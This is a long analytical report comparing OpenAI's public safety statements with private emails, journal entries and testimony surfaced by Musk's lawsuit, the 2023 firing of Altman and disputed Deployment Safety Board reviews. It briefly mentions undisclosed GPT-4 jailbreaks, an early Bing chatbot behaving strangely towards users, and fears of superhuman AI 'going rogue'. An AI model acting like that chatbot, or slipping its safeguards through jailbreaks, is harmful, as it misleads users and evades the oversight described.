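# Private and public views of AI risk: what lawsuits and leaked documents from AI companies show

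## What the documents are and how to compare them with public statements

AI companies publish a lot about the dangers of their technology, in charters, safety policies, chief executives' blog posts and testimony to legislatures. Since 2023, other writing about those dangers has come out, much of it against the companies' wishes. It includes emails and private notes that lawyers obtained in lawsuits, contracts and messages that employees passed to reporters, and statements by researchers who had resigned. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Comparing the two raises the question of whether people inside these companies think AI is more dangerous, or their employers less careful, than the companies say publicly.

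### OpenAI in outline

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) lists Sam Altman (now its chief executive), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk among the founders, and gives the initial pledges as $1 billion. Training large models is very expensive, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time.

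The nonprofit's board kept formal control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, who was back within five days. OpenAI also pays its staff largely in equity, so employees who damage the company's reputation reduce the value of their own savings. For some years, OpenAI's exit contracts put departing employees' equity at risk if they refused to promise silence.

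On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a new structure in which its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, though nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

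Outsiders disagree about how much control that leaves. Murray and Andhov think the Foundation formally controls the company, but in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charity among its shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, argues that the result runs against the charitable mission, but acknowledges that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety decisions and that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. When reading old documents, the date matters more than this dispute, because a memo to the board in 2023 went to people who could fire the chief executive and who owed investors very little.

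### What the leaders had already said in public

AI company leaders had already published some of their fears about AI, so a fear expressed in a private document was not necessarily hidden. In 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* includes this line alongside a decade of similar remarks by other AI executives.

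OpenAI's Charter followed in 2018. In it, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its main duty was to humanity. OpenAI also said it was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

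In its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but said it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It also cited the cap on investors' returns and a nonprofit that could override commercial interests as safeguards, and called independent audits before release important.

Altman testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI "conducts extensive testing", brings in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", and puts monitoring in place. Altman also said that the company had spent more than six months on evaluations, tests for dangerous capabilities and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, for GPT-4,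 then its newest model. These are the easiest claims in Altman's testimony to check, and they can be compared directly with later documents about rushed reviews.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, leaders of the main AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Sutskever, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

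Then in July came OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company wrote that such systems could lead to human extinction, that they might arrive within the decade, and that it had no method for steering one or stopping it from "going rogue". It promised the problem 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. (The base of that percentage is whatever OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a smaller promise than a fifth of all its future computing power.)

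So by the middle of 2023 OpenAI had told the public that its work might lead to human extinction and that it did not know how to control the technology it was trying to build. A private email to the same effect would add almost nothing. But the public statements could also serve OpenAI's interests. Describing a technology as powerful enough to end the world can appeal to investors, and in the same testimony Altman proposed government licences for the most capable models, a rule that established companies could meet more easily than newcomers.

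The tone has since shifted, though not all in one direction. In *Our principles*, a statement of 26 April, Altman (2026) called OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry" and put most weight on getting AI into as many hands as possible. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the promise to stop competing and assist a rival has gone. Altman did write that there would be periods when OpenAI had to solve serious safety problems together with governments and other developers before going further. This keeps some of the old idea, but not the condition that would have triggered the promise. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and the new principles don't say whether they replace it. Earlier in April, after an attack on his home, Altman had written that public fear of AI "is justified".

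Another change of wording, OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement, got more attention than it deserves. Gioino (2026) reported the removal in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates it to 2024, when one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity replaced a longer text. That sentence is nearly word for word the one the Charter has used for the mission since 2018. The Charter goes on to mention "safe and beneficial AGI", which the new statement leaves out, but the change is weak evidence that anyone's estimate of the danger had changed.

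### The safety frameworks as a yardstick

The published safety frameworks are the most useful public documents for this comparison, because a written procedure is easier to test against events than a general statement about extinction. OpenAI first issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI promised in the earlier version to release nothing that it rated above "medium risk".

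The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, and OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. At that level the company must have safeguards even during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

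Under OpenAI's framework, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a leaked memo showed executives overruling the safety advisers on a release, that might be alarming, but it would not by itself be a breach, because the framework gives executives that power. To show a breach, the memo would have to show that OpenAI released a model over a threshold without the safeguards it needed, or skipped the evaluation altogether.

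The frameworks also change, sometimes quickly. In the 2023 hearing Altman called the ability of models to manipulate and persuade people one of his "areas of greatest concern". Goldman and Kahn reported that by April 2025 OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to match California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. The risks it covered included harmful manipulation. These changes were all public, so an employee who complained in private in 2025 that the company had stopped worrying about persuasion would have been describing a published decision.

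In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework again. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. Anyone claiming that OpenAI broke its own rules has to name the version in force at the time of the alleged violation.

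### Three kinds of gap

In this report, a private assessment is what an insider wrote or said about risk without expecting it to be published, and a public position is what the company or its leaders said about risk publicly. A gap is a conflict between the two on the same question at about the same time. There are three kinds of gap, which newspaper accounts often fail to distinguish.

A gap about the size of the danger would exist if insiders privately thought catastrophe was much more likely, or much nearer, than they admitted, or if leaders who warn of extinction in public dismissed it in private. A gap about safeguards concerns whether the company's tests, reviews and promised resources were adequate and whether staff carried them out as described. One gap can exist without the other. A company can be frank about extinction and still skip a test it told the Senate it performs, and someone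 who thinks a particular release was reckless may put the chance of extinction near zero.

One kind of gap concerns employees' freedom to speak. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that there should be "great scrutiny of all efforts attempting to build AGI". A contract forbidding former staff to criticise the company is hard to reconcile with that, whatever the staff believe about the danger. This kind of gap also makes the others harder to detect, because silence from people who cannot safely speak is not evidence that they are content.

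### How private documents become public

Lawsuits supply the best-authenticated documents. In the pretrial stage of a US case, called discovery, the two sides must exchange relevant documents, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath in depositions. Most of this material stays confidential. A document usually becomes public when a party attaches it to a court filing, a lawyer introduces it as an exhibit, or a judge refuses to keep it sealed. These documents are dated, and people often wrote them years before anyone thought of suing. But lawyers choose the ones that hurt the other side, and may quote a single damaging line from a thread of forty messages. The other side can correct some of this by filing the rest of the thread, but will probably do so only if it helps their case.

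A trial does not necessarily settle what the documents prove. Many of them come from Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which the jury decided in May 2026 only that Musk had sued too late.

A leak has no opposing party to supply the missing pages. Someone with access decides what a reporter sees, perhaps out of conscience or to win an internal fight. Readers often cannot tell which, because the reporter has promised the source anonymity. A leaked contract is much stronger evidence than a leaked account of a meeting because readers can check the contract's wording themselves.

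Resignation statements are public, but they count here as testimony about what happened in private, often from people who were close to it. Worried employees are more likely to leave, and worried leavers are more likely to post about it. Colleagues who thought things were fine stay and publish nothing, but so do colleagues who were just as worried and wanted to keep their jobs or equity. The statements could therefore make worry look more or less common among staff than it was, and no number of them would show what share of staff agreed.

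### Five questions for each case

1. What exactly did the person say in private? The wording matters, and so does the length of the extract.
2. What was the company saying in public at that time? A memo from 2023 belongs beside the testimony of 2023, rather than the principles of 2026.
3. Do the two statements concern the same question? Doubts about one product's testing do not contradict a statement about extinction.
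4. Is the source firsthand? A witness who saw a safety review is worth more than one who heard about it from a colleague.
5. What did the speaker stand to gain? Litigants want to win, executives want to raise money, and former employees may have joined a competitor. Platformer's columnist tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Few speakers make the question so easy.

The same comparison can be tried on two public statements, Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and his testimony at the 2023 hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the line, suggested that it might have meant jobs, and asked for his "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a psychologist who was also testifying, told the senators that he did not believe jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what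 was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong".

Altman's 2015 line and his first answer differ much less about the size of the danger than they seem to. The blog post was about superhuman machines, while the first answer was about jobs and GPT-4, after a senator had steered it there. Fourteen days later, Altman signed the extinction statement. Still, when people with the power to regulate the company asked him directly, he gave a vaguer answer than the one he had already published.

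## The founders' emails and notes from Musk's lawsuit

Much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about AI is now public because of a lawsuit by one of them, Elon Musk. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a San Francisco court, alleging that they had abandoned the mission he had funded. The lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it have made public emails going back to May 2015, text messages and parts of Brockman's private journal.

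### From the filing to the verdict

OpenAI answered the first suit within days by publishing some of Musk's own emails. According to Fortune (2024), the company wanted to show that Musk had backed a for-profit business and had insisted on raising "billions" to keep up with Google. Musk filed a new suit in federal court in August 2024, and by November his complaint had grown to 26 claims. Court filings made more emails public, and on 13 December OpenAI (2024) published a longer selection, with names and passages blacked out. OpenAI also countersued, accusing Musk of trying to damage its fundraising with misleading media attacks and a sham offer to buy the company, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

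In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she thought the evidence was unclear but refused to throw out the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, an arrangement that ties donated money to the purpose donors gave it for. On 24 April, three days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. According to Fortune (2026), that left two of the 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). The jury also had to consider whether Microsoft had helped with the breach.

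The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, with more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the argument about AI's dangers out of it. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that she stopped Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, from telling jurors that AGI might wipe out humanity. She considered the word "extinction" prejudicial. Altman and Sutskever had signed a public statement containing that word three years earlier, so the jury heard a milder account of the risk than OpenAI's leaders had given the press. Witnesses did describe Altman's 2023 firing, and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified, but the legal claims concerned money and control.

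On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. They did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI betrayed it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, acknowledged this while welcoming the result.

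The jurors also did not have to say whom they believed, so the verdict does not settle which side's closing argument was right. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told them the defendants could not win unless the jury trusted Altman. OpenAI's side replied that no document and no other witness backed up Musk.

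Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo expected to need the judge's permission to appeal early, because Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. No report of a ruling on an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

The emails are usable whatever the appeal court does, because OpenAI has published several of those that Musk's lawyers put in the court file. The copies differ slightly. In a September 2017 letter, the founders weigh a commitment "given" a non-solicit agreement in the court's copy, but "even" a non-solicit agreement in OpenAI's. OpenAI's copy also gives Altman's friendly reply the same time as Musk's angry one, while the court's copy dates it to the next morning. Neither error changes the meaning much, though OpenAI's timestamp makes Altman look quicker to agree than he was.

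### Altman's proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since somebody would build it anyway, he wrote, it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked.

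Altman published his blog post on the threat from superhuman machine intelligence the same year, and his private and public statements agree on the size of the danger. The email adds his reasoning for building AI despite fearing it, but that reasoning has a gap. Even if nobody can stop AI, a worried person should join the race only if the benefit of making the eventual winner safer outweighs the harm of speeding everyone up. Altman did not discuss the speedup, and Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

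A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought the safest kind of future. "Safety should be a first-class requirement," he wrote. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would govern the lab and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the best use was not obvious.

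In the same email, Altman advised holding back a public letter about regulating AI, which he and Musk had apparently been discussing, until the lab was under way. He could then present it as something he had been thinking about because of the new project, and he suspected that more people would support it by then. He offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

It would be a stretch to call this hiding a view. Altman had told Musk in May that they would "aggressively support all regulation", and planned to publish the letter eventually. But he was choosing when to warn the public according to what suited the lab. (This email came out through the court file. OpenAI's December 2024 selection begins in November 2015.)

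By November Altman and Musk were settling OpenAI's legal form. Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and suggested mentioning it in researchers' contracts. The part of Musk's reply that OpenAI published was about corporate structure. The published emails do not show whether the bylaw was adopted.

### Openness, promised and qualified

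The emails show both public and private views on openness, with dates. OpenAI promised openness in its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, and its leaders repeated the promise in interviews over the following weeks.

On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance, whose name is redacted in the published copy, wrote to Musk after seeing him, Altman and others praise open-source AI. The acquaintance thought the approach could make the world more dangerous and linked to an essay arguing this. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

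Sutskever summarised the essay as a warning about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so fast that nobody has time to react. If that happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps unscrupulous people with the most computers. Sutskever agreed, and wrote that as the company got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

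Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist and main funder agreed privately that the openness was temporary. OpenAI told the public officially about 27 months later, in April 2018, when it wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

OpenAI's founders may have been willing to disclose their reservations about open research soon after they discussed them in private. On 21 March 2016, eleven weeks after Sutskever's email, Brockman sent Musk two answers that he proposed to give a fact checker at *Wired*. In one, he wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved. Brockman's draft didn't mention recruiting, which Sutskever's email had given as a reason for sharing research.

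That omission matters more because the announcement was aimed at recruits. A few days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent", and Brockman said that the messaging mostly needed to appeal to researchers. OpenAI could not match its competitors' pay. In February 2016 Brockman was offering new hires a salary of $175,000 plus an annual bonus of $125,000, which could fall to zero or rise well above that amount depending on performance. He described a candidate who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and worried about the pay cut, and suggested hiring him only if he was excited enough to accept it. Someone giving up that much for the sake of open science would have wanted to know that the founders expected to become less open later.

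On the other hand, recruits did get several years of fairly open publishing, and Sutskever did not write that openness was only a recruiting device. Unusually, the founders' private plan was also more cautious than their public one. Safety can be a convenient reason for a company to keep its methods secret, and it is fair to suspect OpenAI of this in later years. That suspicion is harder to sustain for this email, because in January 2016 OpenAI had no product or investors, and Sutskever was responding to an outsider's safety argument.

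The exchange also hurt Musk's case. According to Bloomberg Government, he argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. But within a month of the launch, he had agreed in writing that it need not share its science.

### DeepMind, deadlines and control of AGI

OpenAI publicly presented itself as a collaborator. Brockman wanted it to enter the field "as a neutral group" and move the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. Privately, Musk was preoccupied with Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years was likely to pass 10%.

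Sutskever's timelines were just as short. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. This depended on having the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years to find. He also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, which did not happen. The forecasts supported a request in the same email to go from 600 of the specialised chips used for AI to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he listed the staff and money the work would need. He probably believed the forecasts, but he also had a strong reason to present them to Musk, who was funding the work.

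In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, relayed a conversation with Altman. She reported that a program's fast progress at the video game Dota was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her account is secondhand, but it suggests that staff were privately revising their timelines in the same month that OpenAI published the Charter.

The most serious exchange was about who would control AGI. By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed billions of dollars and that a nonprofit could not raise that much, and they negotiated over a for-profit for about six weeks. By Brockman's account at the time, Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and he sketched a board of 16 on which he would end up with a quarter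 of the influence.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter. They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but his conduct in the negotiation had convinced them otherwise. They said OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk do so.

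They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns guide them and had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

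In this case, the gap between public and private views concerned safeguards. The founders' drafts of the launch announcement had opposed concentrating the power of AI in a few hands. Less than two years later, they nearly signed an agreement that two of them thought would have allowed one person to hold that power. Nobody outside OpenAI knew this until the lawsuit. The two objected, which stopped the agreement before it did any harm, but the founders lost their main funder when Musk left within five months.

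OpenAI published this letter as proof that it had turned Musk down to protect the mission. That is a fair use of the letter, though it also contains the doubts about Altman.

### Safety as the "moral high ground"

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk again, trying to keep him involved. He urged OpenAI to put "increasing effort into the safety/control problem" instead of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also wrote that OpenAI should say publicly that it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

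That line appears under the heading "Moral high ground", and in the next sentence Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Anyone quoting the line as a private confession of fear should include that context. Safety work was on a list of things OpenAI had to do to keep the moral high ground, along with remaining a nonprofit, if possible, and giving governments unbiased advice.

In 2018 Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. It did not, and in July 2023 OpenAI said publicly that it had no method for controlling an AI much smarter than people. Brockman's private estimate was more optimistic than the later public statement, but he was writing to a donor who was threatening to leave, so the email may have been partly meant to persuade.

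OpenAI also discussed the risks of AI publicly in this period. The draft of its March 2019 announcement of the for-profit, which Altman sent to Musk for comment, listed machines pursuing goals their operators had specified wrongly, people misusing AI and an economy growing out of control.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal is a different kind of evidence because he wrote it only for himself. Its entries on the for-profit plan became public in January 2026. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) quotes one in which he wrote that converting OpenAI to a for-profit while cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt". The Next Web reported that he had written of wanting $1 billion and had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". It also reported that Gonzalez Rogers cited the entries when she let the case go ahead. Brockman testified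 at trial that the mission was his first priority. Local News Matters reported that his stake in OpenAI is now worth around $30 billion.

OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked snippets that tell "a very different story" in context. For example, according to Musk's filing, in 2017 he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI quoted a longer record of his remarks, in which he talked about turning the nonprofit into a B-corp or C-corp, two kinds of business.

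OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it has some force for the journal as well. The words "a lie" alone don't show whether Brockman was admitting to a lie or worrying that he might be about to tell one. The "morally bankrupt" entry can also be read either way. Musk's side took it as proof that Brockman knew the plan was wrong, but writing down such a concern also suggests that he had scruples.

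These entries concern OpenAI's structure and Brockman's motives, not how dangerous AI is, so they bear on risk only indirectly. In February 2023 OpenAI told the public that one of its safeguards was a nonprofit able to override commercial interests. If Brockman, a co-founder, doubted the nonprofit in 2017 and hoped to become very rich, outsiders have a reason to trust that safeguard less.

### Musk's own record

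Musk testified that AGI must be developed safely and that it belonged in a nonprofit, because profit was the wrong incentive for the people building it. His actions have not been very consistent with this testimony. In 2025 he assembled a group of for-profit investors that tried to buy the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit for $97 billion, and he is now developing AGI within SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. The court also heard that when a young safety researcher warned Musk at an OpenAI staff meeting that a race to AGI could be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass".

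Musk's emails show the same kind of gap between public and private statements that he accused others of. In April 2016 he drafted a comment for a *New York Times* columnist, saying that the founders had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be widely spread and "not controlled by any one company or person". Seventeen months later, he demanded initial control.

Musk's motives in court were mixed at best. Two days before the trial, he texted Brockman about settling. When Brockman suggested that he drop his claims against the individuals, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". The jury never saw this exchange because settlement talks are inadmissible.

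Musk could defend xAI with the argument Altman made to him in 2015, that someone will build AGI anyway and it shouldn't be the people he distrusts. He may also be right about OpenAI even if he is being hypocritical. But he is a poor guide to what someone who sincerely feared AI would do.

### Was the fear sincere?

The founders' fear of AI was probably sincere, and it was certainly useful to them. The best evidence of sincerity is the September 2017 letter, in which Brockman and Sutskever risked their funding over a question of control. Sutskever's reply about openness is also good evidence, because he gave up, at least for the future, a principle that was attracting recruits. The 2015 emails are weaker evidence, because Altman was courting Musk, a rich man known to worry about AI. Brockman's 2018 line about everyone dying is weaker still, for the reasons given above.

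In these emails, the founders write far more about who might get AGI first than about whether anyone could control it. Musk feared DeepMind, while Brockman and Sutskever feared DeepMind and later Musk. Fear of a rival is a reason to build faster, whereas fear of losing control of AGI is a reason to slow down. OpenAI wrote publicly about both fears in its Charter, but it was less open about how much the wish to beat a particular rival had motivated its founding.

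This evidence comes from what two hostile parties chose to release. Musk needed emails in which the founders promised safety and a nonprofit, and OpenAI needed ones in which he asked for billions and for control. Neither had much reason to release routine disagreements about whether the research was safe. OpenAI's safety team hardly appears in the documents. When Altman told Musk in January 2018 that some of its members had concerns, the concerns were about a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency.

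## The 2023 firing of Sam Altman and the disputed safety reviews

Musk's lawsuit also produced sworn testimony about a later period, when OpenAI had products, a very large investor and a formal procedure for reviewing new models. Such procedures, which hardly come up in the founders' emails, are a frequent subject of the testimony about Altman's dismissal in November 2023, because people who worked with him believed he had given them false information about safety reviews.

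### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced the decision the next day, removed Brockman from the board and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati soon began working to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. That weekend they also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign or see the management team quit. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened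 in a letter to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever also signed the letter. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

### What OpenAI told the public

In their announcement, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. The Verge Today (2026) reports that conspiracy theories spread immediately. One popular theory was that directors who feared an AI catastrophe had tried to stop OpenAI from building something dangerous.

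OpenAI gave a fuller account in March 2024, when it published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired. According to the summary, the directors had lost trust in Altman, and their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

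OpenAI's public position is that the firing was about trust and had nothing to do with safety. That is hard to accept as it stands because, according to the testimony, some of the broken trust concerned the body that was supposed to check OpenAI's models.

### The Deployment Safety Board

That body was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review models before release. Microsoft described it publicly in the same season as the firing, in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds and reviewed models that exceeded them "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". It added that they had established this process in 2021 and had used it on several models, including GPT-4.

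The DSB's approval did not prove that a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety, according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, said in a *New York Times* story also carried by the NZ Herald that safety protocols like the DSB rarely seemed to slow anything down.

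But the directors had few other ways to know what OpenAI was about to release. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its public release, trying to make it misbehave. His *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes how he learned from an encounter with the board that it had not tried GPT-4 and did not know about its jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Directors in that position depended on the chief executive to tell them truthfully what the DSB had and hadn't approved.

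### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

The earliest dispute dates from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documentation, she found that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from a 2025 book on OpenAI by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised by DeepLearning.AI and TBPN Digest (2025).

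Toner was in a good position to know, because she sat on the board that heard Altman's assurance and she did the checking herself. TechYes reports that she had made the charge in general terms a year earlier, saying in a May 2024 podcast that inaccurate information about safety processes was one reason the board had stopped trusting Altman. She had lost a bitter fight with him by then, which is a reason for caution about her tone, but documents can confirm or refute the number of approvals.

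Altman denies being dishonest but does not seem to have answered this particular charge in public. His state of mind is unproven. He may have lied, repeated what a subordinate told him, or counted approvals he expected soon. It is also unclear whether OpenAI released the other two features without approval, or whether the DSB approved them later.

The direction of the errors can help distinguish carelessness from dishonesty. A careless person should sometimes tell the board that a feature is still waiting for approval when it has already passed. In all the known disputes about the DSB, Altman's alleged errors and omissions made OpenAI's compliance look better than it was. This is evidence against him, but it is weaker than it seems, because the people who collected these examples wanted to show that he was untrustworthy and had no reason to record mistakes that made compliance look worse.

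In May 2023, Altman told the Senate about OpenAI's own testing and outside reviews. OpenAI could have done both while two features still lacked the DSB's approval, so this episode does not contradict his testimony.

### Microsoft's test in India

The best-documented breach was Microsoft's. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2024) that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. By his account, the DSB found out about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

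Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied Kokotajlo's claim about India, saying that the tests there had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the claim as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, noted Microsoft's denial, and warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed.

After the *Times* published the story, Microsoft reversed itself and confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. Shaw said that the company had done more research and found that Bing had run "a small flight", a test on a limited number of users. Kokotajlo's knowledge was secondhand, but Microsoft's confirmation does not depend on him, and companies rarely admit to skipping a safety review unless they did. Shaw's first answer may have been an honest mistake about a small test from well over a year earlier. If so, Microsoft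 could not readily say which models it had tried on the public.

The confirmed test is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statements. In early 2023, when Bing's chatbot was unsettling people in the United States, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may be true, but it omits the test with a version of GPT-4. Later that year, in its response to the UK summit, Microsoft cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been reviewed before release. Microsoft later admitted that people in India had already used a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through that review.

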